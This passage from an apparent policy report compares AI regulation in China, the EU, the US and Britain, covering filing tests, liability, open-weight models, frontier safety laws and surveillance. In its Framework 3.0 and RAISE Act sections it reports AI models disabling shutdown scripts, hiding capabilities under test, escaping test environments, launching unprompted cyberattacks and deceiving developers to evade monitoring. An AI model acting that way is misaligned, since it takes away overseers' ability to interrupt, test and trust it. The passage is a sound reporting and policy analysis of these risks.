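The amended Cybersecurity Law increased penalties, with fines of up to 10 million yuan when a company's failure to deal with banned content has especially serious consequences. Even that is small for the leading developers. Zhipu, for example, raised about 2,700 times as much in its July share sale. Suspension worries them more because it cuts off users and revenue at once. But suspension also applies to the service, so a company can keep training its next model while its chatbot is offline.

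The amended law is also the first of China's national laws on cybersecurity to mention AI by name. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the law's new Article 20 commits the government to supporting research, data and computing power, and to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article gives companies no specific new duty and sets no fine of its own.

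### What a company owes when its AI does harm

Courts can impose costs that regulators do not. In an Opinion analysed by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court based liability for software-only generative AI on fault. Proving harm is therefore not enough to make a provider liable; the provider must also have been at fault.

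The Hangzhou Internet Court had already reasoned this way in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university and, when he challenged it, generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. He sued for about a tenth of that. The judges held that the offer did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable care, so he received nothing.

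Fault-based liability is fairly lenient on developers. They do not have to pay for every accident, but they have a reason to test models and warn users, since both help show that they were careful. Yablonskaya reports that, according to the court's official commentary, developers and providers bear a greater duty of care relative to users as AI becomes more autonomous. The standard is stricter still for robots and other AI with a physical body.

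Liability for harm could slow the release of AI agents more than any filing test has. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, its developer will have to explain why it gave the agent so much freedom. But a court acts only after someone is hurt and sues, and damages would come too late to matter in a catastrophe on the scale that advocates of a pause fear.

### Framework 3.0 on self-improvement, agents and control

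The most direct official treatment of such dangers is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee released it on 14 September under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating through recursive self-improvement. The framework calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to foresee and control the technology's pace and direction.

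They also cite industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could finish a task, others recognised that they were being tested and hid their capabilities, and others broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to operate and interrupt AI, and makes safety tests less reliable. The term *anquan* therefore covers more than censorship.

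Yet the framework's opening principles call promoting innovation and development the "first priority", while the same sentence makes preventing risk the "starting point" and the goal of governance. TC260 carried this wording over from the first framework in 2024, so it should not be given too much weight, but two years of alarming incidents did not persuade the drafters to change the order. The principles call for tolerance towards AI research and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new technology under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties. They also call for prompt action against risks to national security and human survival, but name no level of capability at which a developer should stop.

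Agents get much more attention than before. The committee sorts their risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** an agent may have more access than its task needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- **Planning:** it may misread what the user wants, or an attacker may replace its goal.
- **Tools:** someone may tamper with a plug-in or with the data that it returns.
- **Memory:** false or private information may stay in storage and affect later decisions.

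A nine-page appendix sets out how to manage these risks. Elsewhere the drafters describe agents that began a cyberattack on their own during a legitimate task because it helped them finish. To keep AI under human control, the drafters want laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to work together, and they want countries to agree on norms for catastrophic risks. They also propose grading risks by how intelligent a system is and by where and how widely people use it. If regulators ever tied binding duties to those grades, China would have a way to treat the most capable models differently.

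The committee's list of risks also includes, under supply-chain safety, the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off chips, software and tools. This puts American chip policy on the same list as deceptive models and poisoned data. Chinese officials see falling behind for lack of chips as a safety problem in itself, which makes it harder to argue to them that safety requires slowing down.

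### Guidance that may harden

Framework 3.0 is not law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Beijing legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it "not mandatory" but says regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the previous version, said the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates.

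The filing test shows how such guidance can become binding in practice. TC260 first set out the test's question banks and pass marks in a 2024 technical document that was not legally binding. Companies followed it anyway because the CAC used it to judge filings. The CAC could do the same with tests for loss of control or help with cyberattacks, without waiting for the legislature.

In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If it works as described, outsiders could at least catch a developer that exaggerated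 the safety of its models.

### Open-weight models, where the state has yet to choose

Open-weight models put the state's two aims in direct conflict. They spread Chinese technology around the world, but nobody can recall a model after release. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit them.

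The previous framework said little about open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed its warning that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but found the proposed remedy, more assessment of how security flaws spread, unsatisfying. The new version goes further. It sets out prohibited behaviour and draws red lines for downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Those limits apply to the people who use a model, not to the developer's decision to publish it.

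In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent because Chinese models were catching up with the frontier so fast. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not decided. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had that summer urged countries to encourage open source and, in the same speech, to keep AI secure and controllable. By late October the government had introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

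DeepSeek came close to setting a limit of its own. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that the company would test any model it meant to open without the protections of its online service, then grade it separately in each field:

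| Grade | How the model compares | What DeepSeek would do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best existing open model | Release after routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but short of the frontier | Analyse the risk against red lines before deciding |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference model | Keep the weights closed unless the analysis shows an ample safety margin |

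Zhao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that, for L2 and above, the company's ethics committee would also have to approve releasing the weights. DeepSeek counts self-improvement and resistance to correction among the signs of loss of control, so the policy addresses some dangers that the filing test misses.

However, the grades depend on competitors' models. If another company openly released a stronger model, a DeepSeek model graded L2 would drop to L1, and the company could release it after a routine check even though it was as dangerous as before. Because DeepSeek usually trails the best American models, few of its models would reach L3, so the policy would restrict the company mainly if it caught up. Guancha found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and no Chinese regulation requires the company to put it back.

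### The AI law still to come

A comprehensive law could close these gaps, but China has been preparing one for years. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, the planning agency, told a press conference that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's report on the remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), gave no date for a draft.

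Academics have drafted AI laws of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described one that would protect whistleblowers and extend ethics review to more projects. Both measures would apply to work inside the laboratory, which current rules cover least. But academic drafts have no legal force, and the legislature may adopt little from them.

Those closer to the government seem to have different priorities. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin favour rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions are ready. For now, they would concentrate on removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps in areas such as data, intellectual property and liability. They would also raise the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to a higher level of law, which would make them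 easier to enforce. Since the planning agency announced the acceleration, the law may well do as much to promote AI as to restrain it.

### Which rules slow development

The filing system delays public products in China, and a company that fails must spend time retraining or filtering its model. A delay of a few months can hurt a business that depends on subscriptions, but it matters much less to DeepSeek, whose founder treats sales as a by-product of research. Rules on labels and AI companions change what users see and how long they stay, but have almost no effect on the pace of research. Data rules take up staff time and remove some training material, so they probably slow training a little.

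Only ethics review applies directly to research before a product exists, and companies mostly run it themselves. Liability may eventually restrain agents and robots, but the court's Opinion is too recent to know how much weight judges will give it.

China's regulators have unusual power over releases. The CAC already decides which chatbots may open to the public, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities far more quickly than a legislature could create a licensing system from nothing. To slow frontier development, the state would instead have to end the exemption for research and internal use, or control who may run the largest training clusters, and current regulations do neither.

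## How do European and American restraints differ from China's?

European and American companies can also train a model of any size without government permission. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, much as China's generative AI measures do. California and New York go a little further by asking the largest developers to account for how they use their models internally. The sharpest contrast with China is in whether judges and journalists can challenge the state.

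### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It classifies AI systems mostly by how they are used and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. It also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a Chinese developer with customers there has to follow it.

| Category | Main duties | Start date | Maximum fine for a large company |
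|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No sale or use | February 2025; two newer bans, 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight, a check before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
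| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The above, plus safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and protection from theft | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

Eight bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Nobody in the EU may sell or use AI that manipulates people into serious harm, exploits their age, disability or poverty, or treats them unfairly on the basis of a social score. The Act also bans predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, and inferring race, religion or politics from biometric data. The eighth ban covers most live facial recognition by police.

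The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, one on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it built the system for that purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material because the safeguards are inadequate. But the ban limits what people do with image models without restricting their development. The preamble says it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

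High-risk uses remain legal, but a provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of these uses, the provider does this check itself.

The Act's rules in the last row of the table matter most for frontier AI. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet the other duties and lists four dangers to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's short-lived policy on systemic risks had almost the same four headings, so European law may have influenced it more than any Chinese regulation did. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict,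 withdraw or recall a model.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs the system. An intelligence agency can therefore use tools that the Act forbids employers or police to use, subject to national law and human rights treaties.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delays: the technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and compliance cost more than expected.

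The Omnibus also clarified that companies can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the duties if they put the same design on the market before the new date. This gives them a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Software that screens job applicants or helps the police assess evidence will therefore go without its specific European rules for at least another year, though privacy and discrimination law still apply.

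The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation, and the new powers of the Commission's AI Office support that warning. The office alone now oversees most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, demand access to its AI and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue.

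### Washington's attempts to override the states

The United States has no general federal AI statute. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and his administration has since favoured faster development. Older laws on consumer protection, discrimination and product safety still apply to AI. In 2025 Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. None of these laws requires developers to prove a new model is safe before releasing it.

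State legislatures filled some of the gap, and Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to stop them. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding.

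EPIC, an American privacy group, has contested every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarises its position. That position is broadly right as constitutional law. A state law gives way when it conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a rule that Congress authorised an agency to make. A president's order is none of these, though it can still discourage a state that depends on federal money.

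In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a different objection from a safety group, which thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

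Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### California and New York

The closest American equivalents to Europe's rules on systemic risk are California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

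| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| "Catastrophic risk" | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | The same |
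| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general |

In both states, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the danger. Neither state sets a level of risk at which the company must stop.

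The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes similar behaviour but does not require Chinese companies to report it. New York's duty also has limits, because a model that escapes its developer's control without deceiving anyone counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion.

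New York also requires developers to give officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California has a similar requirement. If a company used a model to build its successor, officials could learn about recursive self-improvement from these summaries months before a product appeared. The public would not see them, because both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public records laws.

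Under one section of the New York law, from January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this resembles a licence, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and gives officials no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

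California and New York both started with tougher bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and an analysis by the California State Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 as well. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act has no such ban, and *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

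U.S. state officials have started to use their powers over AI companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 for information about incidents resulting from its operations and models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). New York's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a separate state office has opened registration for developers.

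### Britain

In 2023 Britain chose to let existing regulators apply existing law to AI instead of writing a general statute. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding duties for developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release.

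### The three systems side by side

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules protect? | The political system and social order first, then users and consumers | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The public from catastrophe, under state frontier laws; consumers and victims of discrimination, under older laws |
| Do they bind the state? | Some privacy duties do, with wide room for public security | Yes for police and public bodies; no for defence and national security | The Constitution and some state and city laws do; there is no federal AI statute |
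| Must officials approve a public chatbot? | Yes | No | No |
| Do they control content? | Broadly, including political speech | Illegal content, some sexual deepfakes, labels | Very little |
| Are there duties about catastrophic risk? | Mostly guidance | Binding duties, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Binding duties to publish and report in a few states, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can challenge a decision? | Courts exist, but the Party controls them and the press | Independent courts and a free press | Independent courts and a free press |

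China and the United States differ most in how they restrict content. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech so strongly that in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a satirist challenged it. But the American government does try to influence what chatbots say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", as his administration defines it. A company that ignores the order loses government customers but can still serve everyone else, while a Chinese company that fails the political questions in the filing cannot open its chatbot to the public.

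Challenges in court matter for companies as well as citizens. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the AI Office imposes on a chatbot provider. Chinese law also lets companies sue government bodies, and some win. But a company whose next product needs the CAC's approval has good reason to change its model and reapply rather than sue.

### Releasing a powerful chatbot

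Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue has built a chatbot more capable than any on sale, using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company wants to launch it in Europe, the United States and China in January 2027.

In China, a company would have to adjust its model until it passed the filing test, including the political questions, then wait for approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and label the model's output.

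**In the EU**, the company would notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and publish a summary of the training data. Users would have to know they were talking to a machine. As Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, from the day it goes on sale, any new system must mark its output in a form that software can detect. The company would need safeguards against sexual deepfakes. It would also have to market the system carefully, because under draft guidance described in Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a general-purpose system could fall under the high-risk rules unless its documents and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. The company could then launch without official approval. The maximum fine for a serious breach of the rules on general-purpose models would be $300 million.

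In the United States, an AI developer would publish its safety framework and a report on the new model, file the New York disclosure statement, and launch. If it broke its own framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of its annual revenue.

American families who blame chatbots for a relative's suicide have sued developers, and the prospect of large damages may worry a company more than a state fine. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. That is tougher on developers than the fault standard Chinese courts apply to software.

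Of these procedures, only China's filing requires an official's approval before the public can use a chatbot. European regulators can still act quickly after a release. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in spring 2023, before the AI Act existed. Meta's assistant reached the EU only in March 2025, long after its American release, following the Irish privacy regulator's objections to training on Europeans' posts. So far, privacy law has probably delayed more chatbots in Europe than AI law has.

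These procedures also test for different things. A politically harmless model that was very good at cyberattacks might pass easily in China but face objections from EU regulators. A model that spoke freely about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but could do nothing dangerous would have difficulty in China and little in the EU. Both models could go on sale immediately in the United States.

### Live facial recognition by police

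Suppose a city's police want to film a festival crowd and check each face as it passes against a list of wanted people.

The EU bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but not to scan a festival for shoplifters. National law must allow the practice, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can begin at once and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

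The EU's AI Act bans police facial recognition only when it is live or nearly live, and treats searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk but permitted. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police ban gatherings such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a petty offence. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the faces.

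British police scan crowds with facial recognition, though no statute was written for the purpose. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed scanning, so the case limited how the police used the technology but did not end its use.

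American rules vary from city to city. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, while many other places have few limits or none. New Orleans restricted it by ordinance, but in May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared. The same year, the news site 404 Media revealed that federal immigration officers were identifying people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

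Chinese police would need neither a judge's approval nor a suspect in a serious crime to use cameras that identify people in public places. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, and it allows such cameras only when public security requires them and clear signs are present. But the police are responsible for public security, so that condition hardly restricts them. Rules that took effect in June 2025 restrict businesses much more. A shop or landlord may not make face scans the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and nobody may install face-scanning equipment in hotel rooms or public toilets.

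Chinese citizens have used such protections against companies. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 because it wanted to scan his face at the gate, and the court made the park delete his data. Someone who sued the police over the festival would have a harder time, since the same Party committees oversee both the police and the courts.

Chinese police have used the technology for much more than finding wanted people. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in the central city of Sanmenxia had run software 500,000 times in one month to check whether people on camera were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. The app was part of a system that flagged people for investigation for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual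 amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The EU now bans inferring race from people's faces, though it leaves police some room to sort biometric data.

In the examples from Hungary, New Orleans and American immigration enforcement, Western officials tested or evaded legal limits, but courts could still rule against them and newspapers could still expose their methods. Chinese law restrains how businesses use surveillance technology, but it does little to restrain the Party's own use of it for political security, and no independent institution can make the Party limit that use.

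### Is China unregulated, and is the West restrained by ethics?

China does regulate AI. Hundreds of chatbots have gone through a regulatory process that no American company faces at home. Chinese developers also label more of their output, and the CAC can take a service offline without first winning in court. China sets few limits on training, which may be why people think it has no AI rules, but American and European companies have nearly the same freedom in training.

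The claim that ethics restrains the West is partly true. Europe's bans on social scoring, reading emotions at work and predicting crime from personality rest on beliefs about human dignity, and some apply to governments as well as companies. But the bans have little effect on the AI industry, because none of the leading developers depends on those uses.

Western lawmakers usually retreated when restraint would have been expensive. California's governor vetoed the stronger frontier bill, New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because of the burden on companies. The White House has spent a year trying to weaken the state laws that remain. No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, the clearest recent case of a Western developer holding back a frontier model. A less cautious rival could have released a similar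 model after publishing the required documents.

### Where the comparison is uneven

China is stricter than Europe or the United States about approval before release, political content and visible labels. It is looser about state surveillance and about catastrophic risk, where it still relies mainly on guidance. It regulates internal research less strictly than New York does and roughly as strictly as Europe does. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers at their company, while in China such protection is so far only an academic proposal.

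Fines are a poor basis for comparison. The top fine under China's amended Cybersecurity Law, about $1.5 million, falls between New York's maximums for a first and a later violation. Judged by fines alone, China and New York look equally mild and Europe looks severe. But Chinese officials rarely need a large fine, because they control whether a service can operate. They can also tell a company what they want in a meeting or phone call that leaves no public record. An American company that received such a call could refuse and go to court.

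Comparing published rules therefore probably understates how much control Beijing has over its companies. Beijing does not necessarily use this control to slow AI down, but if it did delay a model, outsiders might mistake the delay for a technical problem.

When the EU regulates frontier models, it mainly restrains American and Chinese companies. It gives up some convenience and perhaps some growth, but it has no lead in the technology to lose. Europe's strictness is therefore weak evidence that a country at the frontier would hold back, just as China's claims of restraint were weak evidence when its companies were far behind. A law that made Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train less powerful models would be much better evidence, but neither Congress nor any state has passed one.

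## What dangers do Chinese leaders, scientists and citizens see in AI?

China has had an official code of AI ethics since September 2021, when an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The committee asked everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI to improve human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility for it, and learn more about ethics. It specified that people should be free to refuse an AI service, break off an interaction or shut a system down at any time, so that AI is "always under human control". Xi Jinping used the same Chinese phrase in a speech five years later.

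### What "people-centred" AI rules out

Two slogans recur in official writing on AI. "People-centred" is the usual translation of 以人为本, literally "taking humans as the root". "AI for good" stands for several phrases that use *shan* (善), the classical word for goodness. The first slogan goes back to the *Guanzi*, an ancient text on government that advises rulers to look after the people because a well-ordered people makes the state secure. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made it a Party slogan in the 2000s.

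Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2022), compared an earlier list of principles from the same Chinese committee with the EU's. They argued that similar words can mean different things and serve different goals in China and the EU. The Chinese list opens with "harmony and friendliness". Harmony is a Confucian ideal, and under Hu the Party also made it a goal for society.

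Party writers rely more on Marx. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Party journal, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new "tool of production" that should free people from dull and dangerous work. He thinks the fear that machines will replace people is confused and could lead to strategic mistakes. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, argues that Americans and Europeans start from the individual, while developing countries see individual and public interests as a "dialectical" unity and care more about a fair chance to develop.

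If development is a moral right, delaying a useful technology does harm, mostly to poor countries. China's official ethics therefore contains reasons both to keep AI under control and to develop it quickly.

The slogans forbid little in practice. The 2021 norms ban using AI for illegal activities or to endanger national and public security, but they set no penalties and provide no way to complain. A person who walks past a police camera cannot opt out of the interaction. The scholar Chen Zhimin writes in the *People's Daily* (*中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, 2026) that a people-centred approach means protecting human dignity and not letting technology be used to manipulate society or violate rights. The police app that Human Rights Watch examined in Xinjiang should fail that standard, but its targets could not have used the principle to stop it. The code has gained some force over companies and laboratories,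 mainly through the ethics reviews that became compulsory for sensitive research in 2023. It does not name any kind of model that developers must never build.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Official warnings about AI differ in authority. A speech by Xi sets the line for every official below him. A minister's signed article shows how one part of the state interprets that line. An article in a Party journal shows what its editors want officials to think about, whether or not it becomes policy.

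At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Each phrase appears once in the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026). The first of his four recommendations concerned openness and growth, and the second concerned safety. In the same paragraph as the warning about human control, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls.

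In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. Arcesati is not sure that he shares the worries of Western safety researchers, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees one sign that he might in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks of AI, which could mean that he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves.

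Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and did not call for slowing down. 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explanation of the speech from the state broadcaster's website, equates speed with development and stability with safety, and describes laws and ethical rules as the reins. Reins can stop a horse as well as steer it, but the explanation mentions only steering. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had likewise presented safety as making speed possible, saying that drivers cannot accelerate with confidence unless their brakes work.

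### The security minister's fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine linked to the CAC. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reports that Chen's first concern was that deepfakes, influence campaigns and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. His second was cyberattacks that collect sensitive and personal information, and he did not mention human extinction.

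One of his examples was a fake video of Xi or another senior leader that spreads instantly and causes unrest, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026). He also predicted that armies able to choose targets by algorithm would gain the advantage. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that he called two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

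Chen proposes tighter control by the Party and the government, and none of these accounts reports a call to slow AI development. Tighter control might delay some public releases, but a minister who fears American hacking tools and faster enemy targeting has good reasons to want stronger Chinese AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that for Beijing the AI race is inseparable from keeping the Party in control.

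The article appeared just after three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, while the heads of several American AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Puel notes that Chinese executives and leaders stayed quiet. The state-owned *Global Times* reported the extinction warning straightforwardly, in an account that Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates, but it attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

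### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

The strongest language came two months later, on 16 November, when *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article on global AI governance. It is signed Qing Yuan (青原), with no title or institution. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even produce "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

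In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means runaway recursive self-improvement, but jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Either way, the rest of the sentence is about AI goals and human survival, so *anquan* clearly doesn't mean censorship here. The post also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

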